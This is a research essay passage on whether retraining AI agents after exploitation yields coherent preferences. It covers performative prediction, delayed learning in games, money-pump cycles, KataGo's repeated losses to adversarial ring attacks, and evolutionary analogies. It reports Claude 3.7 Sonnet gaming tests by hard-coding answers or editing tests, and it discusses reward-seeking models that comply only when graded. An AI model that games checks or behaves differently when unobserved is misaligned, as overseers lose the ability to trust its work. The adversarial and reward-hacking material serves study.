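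*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed that retraining on data kept from earlier models converges for a broader class of problems than using only the latest data. The swap example has no stable point to converge to, but the swings still shrink if the developer gives equal weight to the data from every past model. Starting from a fully suspicious agent, the successors' suspicion is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2.

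The conditions for convergence are hard to meet. The loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues also assumed that the same model always produces the same data, which stops being true when a seller invents a new trick. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting other forces cause part of the change in the data, which suits a market where sellers deal with many companies' agents. If the model causes only half of the change, the sensitivity limit for convergence doubles, but the stable point moves as the rest of the market changes.

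A stable model may not be the best one, since a different model might attract better offers. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and best models are close under strong convexity and limits on how strongly the loss and the data can react.

### The faster side follows

In Perdomo and colleagues' model, the data adjust fully to each deployed model before the next retraining, so the speed of adjustment plays no role. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, asked what happens when the two sides adapt at different speeds. The slower side leads and the faster side follows. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to write emails that get past it. If the company retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they have to choose emails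 that will still work after the filter has reacted.

The side that adapts more slowly leads, meaning that it moves first and the other side responds. If the developer of a shopping agent has a 6.5-month lag and a seller can try a new trick every afternoon, the developer leads. If the developer's loop takes five hours and the seller changes tricks once a week, the seller leads.

When one side's gain is the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. Suppose the seller has two tricks worth $3 each, and each model can resist only one. If the developer leads, the seller uses the trick the model can't resist and gets $3 every time. If the seller leads, the developer blocks the chosen trick and loses nothing. If each side can choose at random, the seller gets $1.50 on average whichever side leads.

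Zrnic and colleagues also found problems in which both sides do better when the people being classified lead, such as some cases of predicting an outcome from features people can manipulate. But a swindle mostly moves money from the user to the seller, so the developer has good reason to want to follow.

Their two convergence theorems require one side to adapt much faster than the other. The theorem for a slow developer assumes that sellers have time to find good responses between the developer's updates, and that the developer's loss after those responses is a convex function of the model's parameters. The theorem for a fast developer assumes that the developer reaches its own best response before the sellers move again, and that the sellers' behaviour varies continuously with what has happened so far. Both theorems also require losses that don't jump when either side makes a small change.

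The slow developer learns by trial and error. It releases a slightly altered model, waits for sellers to respond, and checks whether losses fall. Zrnic and colleagues simulated 50,000 rounds of this, which would take more than 8,000 years at one release every two months. A developer releasing that slowly would instead have to predict the sellers' responses before release, perhaps with simulated attackers like OpenAI's. It would also gain less from blocking a seller's latest trick, since the seller can switch to another long before the next release.

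### When delay reverses the correction

If the seller never changes its offers, a delay makes the learner lose more, but the correction is still right when it arrives. Once the seller responds to the learner, delay can also push the learner in the wrong direction.

*Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2025) uses Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. The balanced strategy is to choose each side half the time. If both players shift toward whatever has been working, they circle around this balance and drift away from it. "Optimistic" algorithms count the latest result an extra time, as a forecast of the next one, and the players then spiral in toward the balance.

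With a delay of even one round, the forecast is out of date and the players spiral outward again. The sign of

α = *m* − *n* + 1/2

gives the direction, where *m* is the delay in rounds and *n* is the weight on the forecast. A negative α means that the players approach the balance. With *n* = 1, α is −1/2 without delay and +1/2 with a delay of one round. Fujimoto and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of the game in which strategies don't have to be valid probabilities, and saw the same pattern in experiments where they do. Setting *n* to *m* + 1 makes α negative again, so a learner that knows its delay can correct for it.

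*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer algorithm that doesn't need to know the delay in advance. The results cover two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and payoffs change smoothly with the players' strategies. If both players use the algorithm, then however long they play, each one's regret stays below a fixed multiple of *d* + 1, where *d* is the largest number of results outstanding at once. Against an arbitrary opponent, regret grows as √(*T* + *D*), where *T* is the number of rounds and *D* is the total delay. If every day's result arrives 195 days late, that is about √(196*T*), or 14√*T*, the same factor of 14 as before.

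So delay doesn't have to reverse the correction if the learner accounts for the delay. A developer that treats last spring's conversations as a description of today's sellers doesn't account for it. The seller also has no reason to use the developer's algorithm, so the developer can count only on the weaker guarantee.

### One learner or a line of models

All these results are about a single learner that makes every choice, remembers what it has learned and keeps one running total of its losses. A shopping agent with fixed weights isn't such a learner, because any update goes to its successor.

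The theory fits better if the learner is the developer, which can keep records from one model to the next, and each released model is one of its choices. But low regret then means only that the developer's models lose little money in total, not that any of them has coherent preferences.

The developer may also forget what it has learned. In stable conditions, delay adds a single cost of up to $117,000 because the learner never learns the same lesson twice. But a correction for the laptop swaps could disappear, as Cursor's rapid updates to Composer did, when the developer builds a new model. If that happened every few years and each repair took another 195 days, the seller could collect another $117,000 each time. Regret would then grow in proportion to time, as it does for a learner that never updates, but more slowly.

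## Whether training on a known exploit removes the weakness behind it

A successor that refuses the laptop seller's circuit every time may still be just as easy to exploit as the model it replaced. This could happen even if the developer keeps its records and gets the correction into the next training run.

### A correction that creates a new cycle

The shopping agent's rule, to take the faster laptop unless the other lasts more than three hours longer, gave it a cycle among A (the fastest), B and C (the slowest). Now add laptop D, which is faster than A and lasts just as long. The agent prefers D to A and D to B, because D is faster and the others don't last long enough to make up for it. But it prefers C to D, because C lasts four hours longer. The full list is:

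- A over B
- B over C
- C over A
- D over A
- C over D
- D over B

Two of the four possible trios are cycles, A-B-C and B-C-D. The developer knows only about A-B-C. In that trio, the preference for C over A is the only one that goes against speed, so the developer trains the successor to prefer A to C. If nothing else changes, A-B-C is no longer a cycle, but A-C-D becomes one, because the successor now prefers A to C, C to D and D to A. B-C-D is still a cycle, so the total remains two.

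A seller who finds the successor holding A can offer D, then C, then A again, for $1 each. This circuit didn't work on the old model, which would have refused the last swap. A longer circuit, from A to D to C to B and back to A, worked on the old model and still works on the successor, because it never requires the agent to compare A with C.

Whether a correction helps depends on which preference the developer reverses. Let *w* be the number of other options that an option beats. Reversing a preference for X over Y changes the number of three-way cycles by

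*w*(X) − *w*(Y) − 1

At the start, A and B each beat one other laptop, and C and D each beat two. The developer can break the A-B-C cycle in three ways:

| Preference reversed | Three-way cycles left |
|---|---|
| C over A | 2 |
| A over B | 1 |
| B over C | 0 |

All three corrections stop the original circuit, so each would pass a test that replays it. Only the last one produces a consistent ranking, which is C, D, A, B. That ranking puts the slowest laptop first, so a developer whose users like fast laptops would probably not choose it. Replacing the whole rule with "take the faster laptop" would also produce a consistent ranking, D, A, B, C, by reversing both C over A and C over D. But a training example shows the model only one right answer, and many different rules give that answer.

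One correction has even less effect in a larger shop. Twenty laptops make 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, and each pair belongs to only 18 of the trios. Correcting the agent's choice between two laptops can therefore remove at most 18 three-laptop cycles, unless the agent also changes its choices between other pairs.

### KataGo and the ring attack

The best long record of how far such lessons carry over in practice comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*. With about 64 or more visits per move, KataGo plays better than any human.

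In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe training a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. This adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly. It had access to the network's output for any position, but not to its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones, then to surround and capture the whole ring. KataGo usually didn't defend the ring until it was too late. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

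The adversary won 97% of games against a June 2022 KataGo network with 4,096 visits, and still won 72% when KataGo had ten million.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it against the attack. He started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions containing rings, and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. This training worked well against the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games.

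Then the researchers retrained the adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, collected the results of this and three later attacks:

| KataGo network | Training on ring positions | Attack | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computing, as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Retrained ring attack | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
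| December 2023 | 1 year | Second retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Third retrained ring attack | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

At 4,096 visits, the ring attacks won 97%, 47%, 65% and 75% of games. Another year of training on rings clearly didn't remove the weakness. The rise after 2023 doesn't prove that KataGo became weaker, though, because the adversaries differed too.

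The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The adversary uses the gift to rescue stones that should have been dead. The researchers found this attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned to use rings. Searching further ahead protects KataGo much better from the gift attack than from ring attacks.

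In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the second retrained ring attack to KataGo's training. The next adversary made its rings larger and more oblong and still beat the May 2024 network, so a successor may inherit its predecessor's weakness. This adversary took little computing to train because it began as a copy of the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The researchers estimate that it needed about 290 further days on a single graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for the network it beat.

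People can learn these attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, failed more than 20 times with the second retrained attack before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger rings, Pelrine lost twice and then beat the same network at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Only a tiny part of KataGo's public training run was devoted to rings, which may have been too little. Tseng and colleagues tested a much heavier defence. Starting with the June 2022 network, they ran nine rounds of training the network against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved network. While the network was being trained, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. OpenAI follows the same general plan when it trains its Atlas agent against simulated attacks.

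Each new network learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it still beat the earlier adversaries. This is about the best case for late penalties, because every known exploit reaches training, the correction works, and later versions keep it.

The ninth network still lost to new attacks. The final adversary in the series won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, and took 26% as much computing as the network. Another adversary, which hadn't been trained against any of the intermediate networks, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and took 5% as much computing as the network. So the defence helped, mainly by making attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply. The attackers' strategies all involved rings, and differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues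 thought a person could defend against any of them about equally easily.

The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When both had 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of games against the ninth network, which descended from it. Training could similarly make a shopping agent too cautious to accept good offers.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues trained a different type of network, called a vision transformer, from scratch. KataGo's network looked for local patterns on the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The vision transformer reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

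The new network used none of KataGo's weights or games. The researchers' leading explanation for the flaw is the training method the two networks shared. If this is right, a developer who replaces a base model but trains the new one the same way may have to correct the same weakness again.

### Why the repairs were narrow

In comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu gives a plausible explanation. The number of possible ring positions is vast, because a ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and the stones inside it may be safe, doomed or undecided. Rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them, and what it learns about other large fights doesn't seem to carry over well enough. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting mistakes, more or less by chance, and nothing in its training then pushes it to find others. Training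 on that adversary's games therefore covers only a small part of the problem.

The gift mistake seems to have a different cause. Wu found that the network's predictions didn't change when the rule about repeated positions changed. The rule almost never matters, so the network had probably learned to ignore it.

KataGo's training has continued. In the May 2026 release notes, its developers still invite volunteers to lend computing power to the project, and by August the Go practice program KaTrain included KataGo version 1.18.1. The latest network attacked in the table is from May 2024, so we can't tell from these results how a 2026 network would do.

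The KataGo results are evidence about how far a neural network generalizes from examples of its own failures, but they aren't direct evidence about coherence. KataGo doesn't have cyclic preferences. It prefers winning to losing in every game, and it loses to the ring attack because it misjudges the position. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could make the same mistake.

Go should be a favourable case for removing a weakness through training. The rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and KataGo can practise as much as its developers can afford. The defence against the ring attack is also simple enough to explain to a beginner, but months of training examples didn't give KataGo the same understanding. A rule such as "don't pay to get back something you gave away" is simple too, but that doesn't mean a model will learn it from examples of laptop trades.

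### Test-gaming from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4

Language models generalize differently from Go networks, and one episode is more encouraging. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reports that when the model couldn't find a general solution to a programming task, it sometimes wrote code that returned only the answers the tests expected, or changed the tests to match its code. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

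Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out about three months later. Anthropic reported that both were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks that especially invite them. If the older model had taken shortcuts on 40 of 100 tasks, the newer ones would have taken them on about 14.

This is quick compared with the 6.5-month lag in the worked example, but Anthropic had a head start because it first detected the habit while training Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had partly reduced it before release. It also didn't need a customer to report a loss, because it could see from the training run where the model was cheating.

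The new models may have become more committed to solving the user's problem, or they may have learned to avoid the particular shortcuts that Anthropic was looking for. We can't tell which from the size of the drop. It would help to run an experiment like the one in Go, in which researchers train an adversary to write programming tasks that tempt the new model to cheat and measure how quickly the adversary succeeds.

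Test-gaming also continued after Claude 4. Anthropic reports some in its system cards for later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on tasks with no honest solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a similar problem with impossible coding tasks.

### What else changes when training penalizes a fault

A penalty changes the probability of whole responses, and each response has many features besides the one the developer cares about. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out what happens to those other features. Give each response a score *s* for some trait, for example 1 if the response shows it and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the probability of the response after a training step, divided by its probability before. If the average score is *T*, then

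change in *T* = average of (ω × *s*) − average of *s* = Cov(ω, *s*)

The second step works because the average of ω is always 1. The result means that a trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in the responses that training makes more likely, even if the reward does not depend on the trait. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

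In 100 practice attempts at the laptop seller's third swap, an agent might accept 40 times. It might refuse 30 times because it has kept track of what it has paid and sees that it is going in a circle, and 30 times because it recognizes the seller's sales pitch. If a training step halves the probability of every acceptance, the probability of each kind of refusal rises by a third, from 30% to 40%. Keeping track would protect the agent from many other sellers, while recognizing the pitch would protect it only from this one. The penalty can't reinforce one reason more than the other, because both earn the same reward in these attempts.

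If the agent accepted the swap in all 100 attempts, reinforcement learning would have no refusals to make more likely, and the covariance would be zero. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial model that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Training made traits more common if they went along with good actions and rarer if they went along with bad ones, but it couldn't change a trait that no action displayed. A developer can get around this by first training the model to imitate written examples of refusals.

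They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, not on whether the model followed the hint. The equation still closely tracked changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model. However, it only accounts for changes after they happen, so it can't be used to predict whether training on an example about laptops will change the probability of accepting a bad trade in bicycles.

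*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict the effect of a reward before training, using how common a behaviour is at the start of reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. In this model, the average reward rises at a speed proportional to the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted the gains on each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. Changes to the reward also predicted how much a misbehaviour would decrease.

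If this holds for a fault like accepting the third swap, the penalty has less effect as the fault becomes rarer. For a fault that occurs in a share *p* of attempts and loses the agent one point each time, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The spread is 0.5 when the fault occurs in half of attempts, 0.1 when it occurs in one in 100, and about 0.03 when it occurs in one in 1,000. Training would therefore reduce the rate about a sixteenth as fast when it is one in 1,000 as when it is half. A patient seller with many customers can still make money from a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

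### Why varied training may teach broader lessons

In the example of the 100 attempts, keeping track and recognizing the pitch earned the same reward because every attempt involved the same seller. With more sellers, the two habits would earn different rewards. To see how much this can matter in a simplified case, suppose there is enough computing power for ten rounds of training, and each round doubles the weight of any habit that leads to a refusal. Keeping track starts out only 1% as common as recognizing a particular pitch.

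| Training | Growth in keeping track | Growth in recognizing any one pitch | Keeping track compared with recognizing that pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds with one seller | 1,024 times | 1,024 times | Still 1% as common |
| One round with each of ten sellers | 1,024 times | 2 times | About 5 times as common |

The amount of training is the same in both rows. In the second, the broad habit ends up stronger because every round reinforces it, while each narrow habit is reinforced only once. This assumes that the agent sometimes keeps track to begin with, and that what it learns from one seller carries over to the next. KataGo's failure to generalize across rings shows that the second assumption can be wrong.

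Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalises this kind of reasoning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

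In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a general strategy can also be very unlikely at first and still dominate after training, provided that the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the strategy's starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

This suggests that the shopping agent's developer would do better to train it on many variations of a known exploit than on that exploit alone. The developer could vary the goods, the prices, the number of steps and the seller's story, and include honest sellers so that refusing every offer isn't the best strategy. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest training Go systems against a much larger collection of attacks. They couldn't easily do so themselves, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Money pumps should take less computing to produce, since a developer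 can write a program that invents goods and offers them in a circle.

But keeping track and seeking reward are both broad strategies that would win. A model that seeks reward works out what the grader wants and does it, and the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues applies equally to this strategy. Such a model would refuse bad swaps from every seller in training, whatever they sold, but it might accept them from a real seller if it could tell that nobody was grading it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that models that aim at whatever training reinforces have a single goal that applies in every context. Training may favour such a goal because it reinforces widely useful patterns of thought in more circumstances.

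A reward-seeker might even count as coherent. It could consistently rank outcomes by their score and care about the user's money only when it affected that score. This would fit the prediction that AI systems will maximize *something*, but it would do little to protect the person buying a laptop.

Evidence on whether training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Earlier in 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader favored one thing and another authority favored something else. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or the o3 result may depend on something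 particular to OpenAI's methods, and one failed replication from a training course isn't enough to tell which.

### Models became more consistent without exploiters

Measurements of language models' choices suggest that the main cause of coherence acts before late penalties do. If late penalties were the main cause, models should have become more consistent mostly after people began to exploit them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, then looked for cycles among trios of outcomes. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1% of trios for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random.

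These were general-purpose models, and there is no sign that anybody had been running money pumps on them, let alone retraining them on the losses. *AI Revealed Preferences* later found the same decline. Some of the improvement may simply come from models making fewer careless mistakes. Suppose a model has a consistent ranking of three options but answers each comparison the wrong way round with probability *e*. It then produces a cycle with probability

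*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)

If *e* falls from 10% to 1%, cycles fall from 9% of trios to about 1%, even though the ranking never changes. Developers have many reasons to make models answer more reliably that are unrelated to exploitation. So late penalties aren't needed to explain why consistency rises with capability, though they may still explain why a particular model stopped falling for a particular trick.

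These tests have limits. *Utility Engineering* forces the model to pick one of two outcomes, so a model that picks each half the time may be indifferent or, as with the laptop and the bicycle, unable to compare them. The test also presents outcomes in a neutral format, whereas a real seller can design the menu to sway the model.

A low average rate of cycles also isn't much protection against someone who looks for them, as KataGo's losses to a program that can't beat an amateur make clear. In the shop with 20 laptops, if 1% of trios formed cycles, there would be about 11 for a seller to find. The developer could look for them before release by asking the model about all 190 pairs, several times each and with varied descriptions, which would take minutes.

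## Whether penalizing a later model counts as selection for coherence

Suppose a late penalty works so well that the successor refuses the laptop seller's circuit, and tests find fewer cycles in its choices than in the old model's. Exploitation could have selected for coherence, much as predators select for speed in antelopes, or someone could have deliberately repaired the model. These explanations lead to different predictions. Selection doesn't need anyone to intend its results, so if it is at work, coherence should keep rising wherever exploiters are active. If the change is a repair, it will last only as long as somebody wants it and keeps making it.

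### Lewontin's conditions

The best-known list of what selection requires comes from a biologist. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential reproduction:** individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
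- **Inheritance:** parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

The last condition is stricter than necessary. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that if tall parents have more children and height is inherited, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children that generation has. Most later versions therefore require only that the trait itself be inherited.

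Selection doesn't require genes. Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance is enough, and that selection can act on molecules, cells or whole species as well as on animals. So AI models aren't excluded just because they are software.

Variation among these models is limited because every copy of a deployed model has the same weights, so the seller's 10,000 conversations on that Monday all involved one individual. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) makes the general point that a single, monolithic model can't generate heritable variation by itself. There is variation between different companies' models, and among the candidates that one company trains before choosing which to release. But according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), variation has to stay within bounds for adaptations to build up, so a successor that differs from its predecessor in almost everything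 would lose most of what the line had gained.

Selection can occur even when developers change their models on purpose. Godfrey-Smith allows variation to be directed toward improvement, though selection may then explain less of the result. He also sees no important theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection.

Inheritance is easier to find, since a successor can keep weights, data, rewards or working habits. Inheritance requires parent and offspring to be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. The laptop cycle is inherited in this sense if the shopping agent's successor is more likely to have it than another company's next agent.

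The main difficulty with calling this selection is that selection requires differential reproduction. An antelope that a lion catches has no more calves, but an exploited model usually gets a successor anyway, and in a company's main line it gets exactly one, however much money it lost. One could instead count how long each model stays in use, since *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* treats differences in persistence as equivalent to differences in fitness. But companies like OpenAI and Anthropic probably don't decide when to retire a model based on whether someone swindled it out of $3.

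Some experimental systems more closely resemble biological evolution. The language model in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) copies itself, and its copies inherit variations in its program. The original copied itself too well to show whether selection could improve it, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population. Commercial models don't evolve this way, because a company decides which successors to build.

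*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) shows how competition between whole models would improve the distinctions they draw. This result depends on the paper's explicit assumption that lines of models have heredity, variation and selection.

### The Price equation

The Price equation separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying. Let *z* be a model's coherence score, from 0 to 1, and let *w* be its relative success, meaning the number of successors it has divided by the average number. Then

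change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)

where Δ*z* is the difference between a model's score and the average score of its successors. The covariance is positive if the more coherent models have more successors. The other term measures what changes between a model and its successors, which biologists call transmission bias. The formula that Soubki and colleagues applied to practice attempts within a training run is the covariance term alone.

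Take two lineages, with coherence scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Developers build ten new models, six from the more coherent lineage and four from the other, so the relative success of the two is 1.2 and 0.8. The average score is 0.7 and the average success is 1, so

Cov(*w*, *z*) = (1.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ 2 − 1 × 0.7 = 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02

If every successor were as coherent as its parent, average coherence would rise from 0.70 to 0.72. But if each successor scored 0.05 lower than its parent, perhaps because the developers went back to an old base model and lost some corrections, the net change would be 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and the average would fall to 0.67.

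Selection for higher scores does occur in this example, although the models become less coherent. The philosopher Samir Okasha accepts this kind of result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, he holds that a population can undergo selection without changing if transmission bias exactly cancels it. In Godfrey-Smith's example, 12 individuals differ in wealth. Two of the richest have two children each, two of the poorest have none, and everyone else has one. Wealth runs in families, but some children are poorer than their parents, and the new generation has the same distribution of wealth as the old one.

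In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, tall individuals have more offspring on average, and their offspring are taller on average, but average height doesn't change because three of the seven children in the one very large tall family are short. Similarly, the preferences of the most successful shopping agent might not become more common if its company used the profits to train a new base model whose preferences had little to do with the old agent's.

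In a single line of models, each model has one successor, so *w* in the equation is always 1 and the covariance is zero. If a late penalty raises the score from 0.70 to 0.75, the whole gain of 0.05 is in the transmission term, so by this accounting there has been no selection between models.

Selection occurs again if the developer trains several candidates and builds only on the best. Suppose four candidates have coherence scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and the developer builds only on the last. That candidate has a relative success of 4 and the others have zero, so the covariance between relative success and coherence is 4 × 0.8 ÷ 4 − 0.7 = 0.1. But a developer is more likely to choose the candidate that writes the best code. If coding ability is unrelated to coherence, the expected gain in coherence from that choice is zero.

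The equation can't be used to forecast the next generation's coherence without already knowing, or guessing, how the successors will score. But anyone who uses it to argue that exploitation selects for coherence has to say which models are competing and what counts as success.

### The case for selection

Natural selection can improve a population without improving the animals that lose. In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs catch more prey and leave more long-legged pups, but a short-legged wolf that starves doesn't grow longer legs. It therefore seems unfair to demand that the exploited model itself change, or to object that the correction arrives 6.5 months late.

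Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, has defended the even stronger claim that natural selection can't, even in principle, explain why a particular organism has the traits it does rather than different ones, as Helgeson (2013) summarizes in *What selection can and cannot explain*. Other philosophers disagree. But if Sober is right, it is no objection that the old model keeps its cycle until the developer switches it off, because selection is only meant to explain the make-up of populations.

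Parts of AI development do fit this description. Cursor tests each new Composer checkpoint and doesn't release it if the results are bad. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. If OpenAI built the next version from the one it restored, no later model was built from the withdrawn update.

The ordinary late penalty differs from natural selection. A short-legged wolf that starves leaves no pups, but developers often make the corrected model by modifying the exploited one.

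### The case for redesign

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights that produced a failed attempt without anyone having to understand why it failed. A late penalty requires people to read the records, form a theory about the cause and decide what to train.

Two developers who read the same 10,000 conversations could blame different causes for the same losses and so train different successors. A wolf, by contrast, starves regardless of anyone's theory about why. If the successor turns out coherent, this is mostly because the developer understood the problem and wanted to solve it.

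Developers also want to correct some behaviour that is coherent. Grace imagines an AI system that values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Its preferences may be consistent, since a ball on Tuesday can count as a different thing from a ball on Wednesday. But the owner and the system together could have done better, so the system's makers have a reason to change it. This pressure pushes the system to agree with its makers, and it reduces incoherence only when incoherence causes the disagreement.

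Redesigning a model can still be an effective way to change its behaviour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares Darwinian evolution, which works by selection alone, with Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, because it can only spread what already exists. Inherited learning doesn't have this limit. Adaptation is faster still when agents also generate and test variants of themselves, provided learning is effective enough. A developer who writes examples of an agent refusing the third swap doesn't have to wait for some model to refuse it by chance.

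The developer risks selecting for the wrong target. Lo and Zhao prove that with a wrong target, testing more variants only makes the system reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. For example, a developer who penalizes refund requests may get an agent that loses money in ways users don't notice. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct such a mistake, but perhaps only slowly.

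If AI systems start designing their successors, improvement isn't guaranteed either. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this process as a one-way tree of programs, in which fitness can fall arbitrarily low unless one of two further conditions holds.

When a loss affects the next training run in one company's line of models, the process seems better described as redesign than as selection. But selection does happen during the run. Once the developer has decided what the successor will practise and what counts as a mistake, reinforcement learning makes some of its responses more common and others rarer. Which responses become more common depends on which ones the successor happens to try.

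### Whether local corrections add up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, thinks this inner process builds coherence. Suppose an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing an apple overall. Training the agent not to do this makes a few of its decisions consistent with one another. He thinks enough of these corrections can together roughly approximate a utility function, even though no part of the agent enforces overall consistency. He also expects consistency to generalize, because plans that fit together are useful for nearly every difficult task and training will reward them nearly everywhere.

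However, local corrections don't always make a system coherent overall. In the four-laptop example, reversing the preference for C over A removed one cycle but created another, and correcting a few rings was far from enough for KataGo. Yudkowsky's argument requires corrections that cover many connected choices, which ordinary training on a wide range of tasks may well provide.

Another objection is that money pumps need somebody to run them, and it is hard to see who would do this to an AI system much more capable than people. Financial markets and negotiations with people might penalize some inconsistencies, but an agent could learn to be careful in those settings and stay inconsistent everywhere else. Becoming consistent also has a drawback for the agent, which has to give up at least one preference in each cycle.

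Yudkowsky's example still holds despite this objection because the agent can waste an apple without meeting a swindler. It supports the case for coherence but not for late penalties, since the agent loses its apple while doing an ordinary task and the developer can correct the waste during the original training run. This fits the finding that models became more consistent before anyone had exploited them.

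### Selection among developers

Selection may occur among developers rather than among models. Developers differ in how they train their models. They copy successful methods from one another's papers and hire one another's staff, which is cultural inheritance of the kind Lewontin allowed. If customers leave a company whose shopping agents lose money, its methods will become less common. This meets all three conditions without requiring any model to learn or reproduce, and a lag of several months hardly matters in a market that operates over years.

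This level also fits the Price example best, because different companies can have more or fewer successors. But the example assumed a very strong connection between coherence and success. The covariance equals the slope of success against coherence times the variance of coherence. The scores of 0.8 and 0.6 are each 0.1 from the average, so the variance is 0.01, and the slope is 2. A lineage that is 0.1 more coherent than average therefore has 20% more successors than average.

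If an extra 0.1 of coherence increased a company's success by only 1%, the slope would be 0.1 and selection would add 0.001 per generation. Raising average coherence by 0.1 would take 100 generations, or almost 17 years at one release every two months, even if inheritance were perfect and variation never ran out. Training methods will change many times for other reasons in that time.

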